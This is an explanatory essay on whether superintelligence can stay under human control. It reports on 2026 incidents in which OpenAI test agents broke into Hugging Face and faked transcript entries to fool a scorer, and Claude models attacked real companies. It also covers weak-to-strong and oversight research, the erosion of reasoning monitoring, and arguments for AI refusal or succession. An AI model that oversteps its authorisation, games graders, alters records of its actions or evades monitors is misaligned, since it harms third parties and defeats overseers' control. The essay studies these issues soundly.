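| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | Security staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared software until it failed | OpenAI closed one hole, wiped the message board and restarted the tests |
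| 8 July | Built a new message board | No one intervened |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Still had a foothold inside OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Took over an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the test and to connect its agents with the attack |

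On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events and recognised the work of an AI agent system, but could not tell which model was behind it, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. It had also contacted law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored outside the company.

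The "nearly two weeks" that Sanders's office mentioned is about right if the count starts with the new message board on 8 July. Counting from the first note in May, OpenAI took more than two months to understand what was going on. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led to a quicker response.

Luck may have played a part in how the attack ended. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators' software had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but don't know which one. The attack had already lost most of its force when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the research model's whole family by 23 July, but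 it found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI says a primary cause of the incident was that agents tried to look up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion, because most of the agents on the board already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any exercise.

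The agents didn't submit these flags. Some had inferred from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had found its flag in the wrong way. They looked for a way to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched that check on, so an agent could have scored full marks without the attack by submitting the flag it had.

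The evidence on motive comes from the reasoning the models write before they act. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and they think the two motives often overlapped, so they differ from OpenAI in emphasis. Neither they nor OpenAI found agents that wanted to harm Hugging Face. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

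But agents did identify the attack as outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

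A few agents refused. One called the activity "clearly infrastructure hacking" and wrote, "We should not." Others objected to particular tactics but took part in the rest. One agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering, though the email would have gone out through a computer the agents had already broken into.

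The agents also faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts to test whether they could alter the record of their own actions. The fakes that investigators found were small and obvious, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer. Investigators found only weak, rare signs of agents trying to hide from people, such as an innocent-sounding description on a malicious file.

Readers may fairly question how far to trust this account, since OpenAI chose the period to investigate and could remove confidential details. The investigators do say where they are unsure. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent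 it was examining. The investigators could not question the main research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

### Anthropic looks back

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It found these incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, the earliest from April.

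Here Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm running the tests had left the connection open, so the models reached the internet without breaking out of anything. Their task was to break into fictional companies, and they mistook the real ones they found for part of the exercise.

Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, identified its target as a real company during the attack and continued. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" if the attack was real, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target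 was real, but it had already broken in.

Anthropic sees these cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It is somewhat reassured by the newest model's behaviour, but warns against drawing conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. For human control, it is more troubling that the attacks went unnoticed for so long. Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it had managed to reach knew of them until Anthropic reviewed the transcripts.

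### A model that OpenAI held back

In September, OpenAI caught a problem in internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved the model, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done, and it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original Wall Street Journal report did not name the evaluations.

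In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks. It was also more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Customers want an agent that gets past obstacles, but limits on its authority are also obstacles to finishing a task. Jain said it remains hard to find the right balance.

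More capable models don't always overstep more, though. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. But a model can behave better in tests while its written reasoning becomes a poorer guide for the people monitoring it, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes.

### Can a weak supervisor train a strong model?

In all of these cases, people could work out afterwards what the systems had done and see that it was wrong. The argument about superintelligence concerns human supervisors who couldn't do this. Researchers can't test that situation directly, so in December 2023 OpenAI tried using a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong one in place of the superintelligence.

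Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model, roughly at the level of GPT-2 from 2019, to do a task using correct answers. The small model then labelled new examples, making many mistakes, and they trained GPT-4 on those faulty labels. To see how much the mistakes had cost, they trained another copy of GPT-4 on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

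(student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong model trained on correct answers − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the properly trained strong model gets 90%, and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, or half the gap. The score is zero if the student does no better than its supervisor, and one if it matches the properly trained model despite the faulty labels.

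On a set of language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap between that model's performance and what GPT-4 achieves with correct labels. That rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to favor GPT-4's own confident answers over the weaker model's labels. Ordinary training on weak labels recovered only about 10% of the gap in predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to how companies train their assistants. On chess puzzles, models trained by the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of it.

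A strong student can beat a weak teacher because it already has much of the relevant knowledge, and the teacher only has to bring it out. This is encouraging for human supervision, but Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why supervising a superintelligence might be harder. A system that predicts people very well might learn to reproduce their mistakes, whereas GPT-4 had no special skill at imitating GPT-2's. GPT-4 had also read vast amounts of text in which people did similar tasks, but no such text exists for work that no human can do. A third difference, which matters more for the argument, is that GPT-4 had no aim that it could have served by misleading its supervisor.

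*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) later examined that harder case, treating supervision as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system that tries to get something past it. It estimated that when the system was 400 points ahead on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game but only 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a flaw planted in code. The rates fell further as the stronger system improved. These results come from games, but they suggest that the success of oversight depends heavily on the kind of task.

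Anthropic has tried using AI to improve the supervision of AI. In an experiment published in April 2026, two human researchers spent a week on the weak-to-strong problem, using small open models, and recovered 23% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem and recovered 97% within days. Some of these agents tried to game the score, and their best method gave no clear improvement when Anthropic applied it to one of its production models.

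In August 2026 Anthropic reported a broader result: automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures. This is the best evidence yet for an optimistic answer to the premise about checking. If AI can find and test fixes faster than people can, supervision might improve along with the systems that need it. But mitigation makes a failure rarer or less severe without necessarily eliminating it. Researchers, whether human or automated, also need a failure that someone has already noticed and can measure, so they can't work on one that never appears when the model is tested. The automated researchers' own work also needs checking. Wijk and colleagues had to trust AI assistants whose work they could only spot-check, and found that the assistants sometimes played down the bad behaviour they were meant to report.

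### What this evidence says about the argument

These systems overstepped while trying to complete, or appear to complete, tasks that people had given them. None was a superintelligence, and none is known to have pursued a purpose of its own. They were taking hacking tests with safeguards off, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often an ordinary assistant would do the same. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

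The incidents support the premise that training leaves aims unsettled. OpenAI wanted agents that solved exercises, but training produced agents that pursued a passing score, an aim nobody had chosen. The company found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them. It understood how far the agents would go for a passing score only after the break-in.

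The evidence is mixed on the premise that almost any aim gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. The agents collected passwords, computing power and internet access with no clear idea of how these would help, much as Omohundro predicted. But they showed little concern for their own survival. Agents volunteered for experiments likely to end their run or fail their exercise, so that others could learn from the result. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This fits the theory better than it seems to, because the theory treats survival as useful only while it serves an aim, and these agents had come to share one. Still, the incident offers no example of a system resisting shutdown. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the agents took it for a technical fault and waited.

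Checking was already a problem because the agents sent too many messages for people to read in time, though a person could have understood any one of them, given enough context. Better monitoring can solve this. OpenAI's own estimate, made with hindsight, is that the system it now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. The harder problem of work whose flaws no human could recognise, even with unlimited time, did not arise.

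The premise that a smarter system would beat the people trying to stop it remains untested. Less than two days after finding the first working passwords, the agents had spread through much of Hugging Face's infrastructure. But once people knew what was happening, Hugging Face revoked the credentials and OpenAI switched the models off, and no agent prevented either. People regained control in every one of these incidents, although "regained" may not fit Anthropic's, in which the runs had ended before anyone knew control had been lost. OpenAI's first cleanup, on 5 and 6 July, did not last, and agents had a new message board by 8 July.

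Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly point out that ordinary precautions would have prevented much of this. OpenAI made familiar security mistakes when it gave many agents the same credentials, left its monitors off during the tests, and kept going after an alert in June. Their view also implies that companies will take such precautions because uncontrolled AI is bad for business. But OpenAI took them only after the break-in, despite strong commercial reasons to be careful. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described OpenAI's technical report as an account of warning signs the company had missed or failed to act on.

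Some future observations would strengthen the case for expecting loss of control. The clearest would be an agent that understood people were trying to shut it down and worked to prevent it, especially during ordinary use with the safeguards on. Another would be an agent that hid its actions from its operators to pursue something nobody had asked for. A steady rise in overstepping across model generations, on the same test with the same safeguards, would also count, though the record so far is mixed.

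It would count against the argument if agents given an impossible task and a way around their restrictions reported the problem and stopped. OpenAI has begun training its models to do this. If more capable models did it reliably without being monitored, the premise about training would be much weaker. This evidence would carry less weight if the models could tell they were being tested, as the ExploitGym agents could. Weak-to-strong experiments could also count against the argument if students kept recovering most of the performance gap as their teachers fell further behind, including on tasks where the students would benefit from misleading the teacher.

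How long developers take to notice a problem is easier to measure. In July, Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest case. If developers began catching such behaviour within minutes, and outside investigations confirmed that they missed few cases, we would have good reason to think that human control was keeping up with AI capability.

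## Who wants superintelligence, and under whose control

Several of the companies whose agents broke into other people's systems in 2026 still plan to build superintelligence, and they promise that people will stay in charge of it. If they can keep that promise, nobody intends to build the uncontrolled superintelligence that worries Sanders. Other people want superintelligence mainly for growth and national strength, or think it should be able to disobey. A few would be content to let it replace human rule.

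### Build it and keep it under control

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI division, asks almost the same question as Sanders, which is what kind of AI the world really wants. His answer is "a subordinate, controllable AI", by which he means very capable systems that mostly stick to one field, have little autonomy and always work for people. His main example is medicine. Suleyman reports that Microsoft's system correctly diagnosed 85% of the hard cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as a challenge for doctors, while doctors got about 20% right at most.

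The case for this approach is that most of what people hope to get from superintelligence, such as cures and cheap energy, would come from solving particular problems. A system can diagnose illness without being able to run a company or break into a server, and doctors can often check its diagnosis with further tests.

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires breadth, so a system that only diagnoses illness doesn't qualify. Suleyman makes the control problem easier partly by proposing to build something other than superintelligence in this sense. His plans also include a broader system, an AI companion that would help everyone learn, work and manage daily life. He says nobody he has met in the field has "a reassuring answer" to how to guarantee that general superintelligence is safe, and he concedes that less safe versions might develop faster. Suleyman says Microsoft rejects the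 idea of a race, but Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) took the project as a sign that the company meant to catch up in that race.

In Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg proposes that everyone have a broad "personal superintelligence", an agent that pursues its user's goals. He argues that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, but that many personal agents would keep one another in check. For example, he expects that a person who alone had a superintelligent lawyer would win in court even when in the wrong, but that trials would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

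The lawyers keep each other in check because a judge enforces the rules and neither lawyer can destroy the court. But an attacker with an engineered disease needs to succeed only once, and millions of well-advised neighbours may not be able to stop it. Zuckerberg's answer is to restrict dangerous materials, develop cures faster and change course if harmful cases appear. Casey Newton objects in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that this plan doesn't cover a first case so bad that it leaves no chance to change course. He also thinks Zuckerberg has replaced the question of whether people can control these systems with the question of who gets them. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of Meta's competitors.

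Zuckerberg argues that personal agents would be safe because people won't trust an agent with their private affairs if it works against them. If billions of people use such agents and examine them closely, he reasons, developers must have solved alignment with individuals. But widespread use shows only that people trust the agents, and an assistant that merely sought its user's approval could also earn that trust.

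He is less reassuring about recursive self-improvement. He writes that any AI doing it is "by definition" pursuing its own goals, and that a company that gives self-improvement too little computing power will fall behind. He doesn't consider this harmful in itself as long as most computing power serves people. So the head of one of the largest developers partly accepts Sanders's description, since he expects some AI to direct itself and hopes the rest will outweigh it.

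His own numbers show how difficult that could be. Zuckerberg supposes that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of computing. Suppose that it runs on a share *s* of the world's AI computing power and that everyone else's agents run on the rest without the improvement. The system outweighs all of them together when

100*s* > 1 − *s*, or *s* > 1/101.

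That is just under 1%. Companies could devote 99% of their computing power to people's goals and still leave the self-improving system slightly ahead. Zuckerberg's plan therefore works only if people's agents get most of the improvement almost as soon as the system finds it.

OpenAI sets a stricter condition. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls it obvious that nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to "robustly align and control" it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, write in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that they want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", but think automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous.

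A condition on deployment would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The company has since widened its promise. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, pledges that the company will slow or stop the development as well as the deployment of systems that it can't make safe enough. He adds that nobody is yet doing fully autonomous self-improvement and that OpenAI shouldn't pursue it until it can be done safely.

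None of these companies has proof that it could control a superintelligence, and Pachocki comes close to admitting this. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the two main ways of training a model to behave well. Developers can reward good conduct during training, but the model may not behave well in situations that training didn't cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, followed a rule against tricking people but ignored other limits. Developers can also build on the good conduct in the text a model learns from, but later training on very hard tasks can teach the model to bend its principles to get results.

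OpenAI's main check on both methods has been to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, which OpenAI has to supervise, and that supervision creates an incentive to make the reasoning look good. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

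Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing is that other people will build dangerous AI, and only strong, aligned AI will be able to secure computer systems against it or stop rogue agents as they act. He also thinks researchers will need AI's help to solve alignment. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's admission that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned, full self-improvement.

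In the meantime, the public has to rely on OpenAI's judgement about when to stop. *Our principles*, which Altman published in April 2026, allows the company to change its principles as it learns more. That is reasonable, but it makes it harder for outsiders to hold OpenAI to a promise. The company has shown that it will sometimes stop even when stopping sets it back, as when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Lehane now wants Congress to make safety requirements compulsory.

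### Encourage it for growth and strength

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", Common Dreams reported. He said he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. A few days earlier, he had suggested that AI might eventually make up as much as 25% of US GDP, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens artificial intelligence as ‘super intelligence’, dismisses AI risk concerns*.

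The economic case is that growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution could pay for medicine, pensions and much else, and every year of delay would hurt people who need those things now. Trump also made a strategic case, telling the assembly that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". Khaama Press' *Trump Says US Will Officially Rename AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that he would leave misuse to the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies. Governments treat many technologies this way, letting people build freely and punishing those who do harm.

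Punishment works less well when no person intended the harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. If a system did permanently escape control, prosecutors could charge its makers, but that would not restore control. A country that built a superintelligence it couldn't direct would not have won in any useful sense. Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and compared them to warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses.

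In the same speech, Trump announced that US government documents would replace "artificial" in "artificial intelligence" with "super", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. He had been polling the public on alternatives. "Supreme Intelligence" did badly, which he blamed on its association with the Supreme Court. He then offered a choice between "Superior" and "Extreme".

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, thought the speech showed that Trump did not know superintelligence already had a specific meaning. If so, he may have been promising only to encourage the AI industry, which many people who fear superintelligence would also support. Casar took Trump to mean the dangerous kind of superintelligence. It is unclear from the speech which reading is correct.

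The new name makes this confusion hard to avoid. In official documents, "super intelligence" would now include the software that filters a department's spam, so the government would need another term for what Bostrom described if anyone built it. A voter who hears that Sanders wants to ban superintelligence could reasonably think he wants to ban chatbots, and an official who praises super intelligence for shortening hospital queues may seem to endorse the system Sanders fears. The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed a week later also has the new term in its name.

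### Build it so that it can refuse

If engineers succeed in building a superintelligence that does exactly what its owner tells it to, the owner might be able to rule without anyone else's consent. Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but writes for himself, explains in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) why that would be new. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to carry out their orders, officials to run the state and taxpayers to fund it, and all of these people could withhold their help. If machines do the fighting and the paperwork and data centres produce the revenue, a ruler can manage without them, and Ball warns that people might still vote but have no power.

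*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways people might seize power using AI that obeys them. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. An insider at an AI company could secretly train its models to serve her, and that loyalty might carry over to every system those models helped build. Or a small group could keep the strongest AI to itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than the group's opponents.

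One remedy is to build AI that refuses such orders, as some soldiers have refused to fire on crowds. Anthropic takes this approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which describes the values and character it wants training to produce. The constitution lists a few things Claude must never do, and one is to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

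The constitution gives Claude much less freedom to resist correction. When Claude's priorities conflict, Anthropic generally wants it to put safety ahead of its other ethical values. Safety here mainly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude may argue or decline to take part in something, as a conscientious objector would, but it must not lie to the people responsible for it, sabotage their work, copy itself to another computer, or resist shutdown or retraining.

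If a president who has lost an election tells Claude to plan the arrest of the officials who counted the votes, Claude should refuse. If he then got engineers to retrain the model until it agreed, Claude could object but should not stop them. Claude's constitution covers a similar emergency, in which somebody steals the model or people inside Anthropic bypass the company's official procedures. In that case, Claude should stop helping and become passive, but still not fight retraining.

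| Design | Response to an order to help with a coup | Response to shutdown | If training gave it bad values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | Helps | Accepts it | People can correct it |
| Can refuse, but accepts correction | Refuses unless someone retrains it | Accepts it | People can correct it |
| Follows its own judgement | Refuses if its values are good | Accepts it only if it agrees | People may be unable to correct it |

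Anthropic chose something close to the middle row because nobody can yet verify a model's values. If training has gone wrong, people need to be able to fix it, and a model with bad values may be as confident as one with good values. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that Claude should accept correction even when resisting would be right. It says it hopes to allow Claude more independence as trust grows.

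This arrangement protects people well against a user who can't retrain the model, but poorly against anyone who can. Anthropic also says that the constitution applies to the general-purpose versions of Claude and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, which matters because the systems most useful in a coup may well be specialised. A written value doesn't guarantee behaviour either. Claude Mythos 5 objected to publishing a malicious package, then reasoned its way past the objection.

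Soldiers decide individually whether to obey, so a would-be dictator can't be sure how many will refuse. Copies of one AI model will tend to decide the same way. If the model recognises the coup, every copy might refuse to help, which would be a better safeguard than any army has offered. But a lie that fools one copy may fool them all, whether it hides a coup or convinces the model that a lawful government's police are plotting one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want additional protections, including audits for hidden loyalties and rules that keep any one person from having sole use of the strongest systems.

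In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a superintelligence with far more independence than this. It would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", then act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they didn't. Part of the appeal was that people would have less reason to fight over who programmed it, since the programmers' wishes would count for no more than anyone else's.

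Such a system would serve people without taking their orders, and could overrule their current requests based on what they would want if they were wiser. Nobody could check that it had worked this out correctly. People's wishes might also stay far apart however much they learned. Somebody would have to decide in advance whose wishes to include and how to improve them. Yudkowsky himself later argued that the plan was far too complex to get right on a first attempt.

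Some philosophers object to human control of AI for the AI's own sake. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza have argued that an AI with a mind like a person's would deserve the same moral consideration. They think it would be wrong to build such a being to be content with servitude, or too ready to sacrifice itself for its owners. Corrigibility looks uncomfortably like that kind of servitude. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended building robots that want to serve, because serving would satisfy them.

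The dispute matters only if AI systems can have experiences or interests of their own. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that some AI system already had subjective experience, 25% that one would by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Researchers and US adults also said what rights they would give an AI system if they were confident it had subjective experience. Autonomy and political rights were among the least popular. Suleyman has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous".

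People would not have to free a superintelligence just because it had interests, since people have interests too and still answer to courts. But controlling it might involve rewriting its values, which courts don't do to convicts, or switching it off, which might be closer to killing it than to jailing it. If controlling such a mind would wrong it and releasing it would endanger everyone else, the obvious solution is not to create it. Someone who cares a great deal about AI welfare could therefore support Sanders's ban.

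### Let it take over

A small number of people accept that AI will replace human rule, and some welcome it. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines humanity's "mind children". In *Robot* (1999), he pictured people living in comfortable retirement, supported by taxes on fully automated companies, while their artificial descendants did things people never could. He thought people should give these descendants every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

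Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, has made the most systematic case. He laid it out in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so superintelligence will follow.
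4. Over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or people enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. In a 2023 talk he urged people to prepare for this rather than resist it, and asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. He thinks people could be proud of these beings, as parents are of children who surpass them.

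Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the fourth step because they think people can keep capable systems from gaining power. The first step makes coordination difficult, but governments with no common view of the good life have agreed to ban particular weapons. Even if all four steps hold, they show only that succession will happen, not that people should hasten it.

The comparison with children also has limits. Parents usually choose to have children and expect to share the world with them for decades, whereas most of the people AI would replace have not chosen it, and Sutton has allowed that AI might displace humanity from existence. It is also uncertain whether the successors would be conscious. Bostrom has imagined an advanced civilisation full of economic and technological marvels in which nothing is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland with no children. The writer Daniel Faggella favours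 eventually handing the future to what he calls a worthy successor, but only one that is conscious and able to keep creating new kinds of value. Nobody could confirm that a machine was conscious with the tests now available.

Accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, are divided over human control. The founders of "effective accelerationism", which began online in 2022, wrote that the movement had no particular loyalty to biological life. The investor Marc Andreessen wants speed just as much, but in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) he described AI as a computer program that people own and control, like any other technology. He and Sutton could therefore oppose the same ban for nearly opposite reasons.

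### Which humans?

Sanders wants the American people and people throughout the world to decide, and Trump wants the United States to win. Suleyman writes that all of humanity must help to contain superintelligence, but doesn't explain who would give the orders when people disagree. Anthropic keeps the final say over how Claude is corrected, which it exercises through its official procedures. It says this is because it is legally responsible for the model, not because it has any special wisdom. All of these arrangements count as human control, and so would a dictatorship in which one man owned the only superintelligence and it always obeyed him.

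Giving everyone a personal superintelligence would not give them full control over it. Customers could tell it what to do, but the company would still train the model, set its limits and decide when to replace it. Zuckerberg says that no one, including him, should make such decisions alone, and he is giving Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models. Altman wants democratic processes to settle the most important questions about AI, but neither proposal yet gives users a vote.

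People who are equally afraid of losing control can want opposite policies, as in the dispute over open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, lets anybody run the model and change it. This appeals to people whose main fear is a coup, because no government or company can then keep the model to itself. But those who mainly fear the AI will see it as a disaster, because nobody can switch off copies running on thousands of strangers' computers. A single, closely guarded national project would be easier to shut down, but also easier for a would-be dictator to capture.

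Zuckerberg has expressed both fears. In July 2025 he wrote that, because of the risks from superintelligence, Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). By August 2026 he saw the greatest danger in labs that keep their powerful models to themselves, and he promised that Meta would soon release some open models again. He made the promise days after news that one of Meta's models had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

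Ball doesn't want a world in which any malicious person can easily harm millions, or one in which one or a few companies control the economy. He cites Hugging Face as a warning that spreading AI widely doesn't solve everything. He proposes that when an AI does something with serious consequences for bystanders, investigators should be able to trace the act to a responsible person or a human-run organisation, while people stay free to use AI anonymously for most other purposes. He admits that these principles are in tension, and his team has only begun to work out how to balance them.

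## What the public says when asked

No country has held a vote on superintelligence, so polls are the best evidence of what people want. In polls from 2023, 2025 and 2026, majorities of Americans opposed building it, at least for now. Those majorities include people who want quite different things, and some would support building it if engineers could show that such a system would stay under control.

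### Never, not yet, or more slowly

The most detailed poll dates from autumn 2025, when Aguirre's Future of Life Institute commissioned the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette to ask Americans about "superhuman AI". The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% wanted it never built, or not built until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30% said never, which leaves 34% who would wait for scientists to agree. Another 16% wanted companies to build it in the normal course of business or as quickly as possible, and 16% fell in between.

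For now, people who say "never" and the 34% who say "not until it's safe" can support the same law. If engineers produced a convincing proof of safety, the second group's condition would be met, and less than a third of adults would remain firmly opposed.

In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% of them, and 63% of Republicans, were in favour, while 25% of all those polled were against. The 68% is more than twice the share who had said "never" a year earlier. The summer's break-ins may have changed some minds, but the different answer options alone could explain most of the gap. Voters who wanted to wait for proof could only support or oppose the bill. If nearly all of them supported it, they and the "never" group would together make up about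 64%. The proposal also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so someone who wanted only the pause might still have supported it.

Later that month, a Bryson Gillette poll of registered voters found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). Here too, opponents could have meant that companies should never build it or only that they should not build it yet.

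*Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News/YouGov, 2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development, but very few think it should stop completely. Most think the United States needs AI to stay competitive, and they see a chance of medical and scientific breakthroughs.

This doesn't contradict the polls on superintelligence, because CBS asked about AI as a whole, including software used to draft letters and look for new drugs. A person can want better medical AI, want companies to develop it more slowly and want nobody ever to build a superintelligence. The CBS result is good evidence that Americans would reject a halt to all AI, but weak evidence about a ban on superintelligence alone. It is a bigger problem for the bill's sponsors, because the bill would also pause work on other advanced systems.

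Support also falls as the proposed step gets more drastic. In October 2026, 64% of adults told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). In September, 55% had told Reuters and Ipsos that slowing down would be good, and 13% that it would be bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). When the British firm Public First asked people that same month to choose between pausing and continuing, in a poll for Politico, 48% of Americans chose a pause, 31% chose continuing and 22% didn't know (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). Different firms asked these questions, so the differences between the figures are only approximate.

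Sanders asked about AI acting independently of human control, and Americans come close to agreeing that humans should keep control. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

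A question like that is easy to agree with. Even Suleyman, Altman and Zuckerberg, who are trying to build superintelligence, say that people should stay in charge. People are divided over whether anyone could control it. In Bryson Gillette's 2026 poll, 61% of voters thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligence. A similar share, 58%, opposed building it, and the two groups may well overlap heavily. If so, much of the opposition rests on a prediction about control, and new evidence could strengthen or weaken that opposition.

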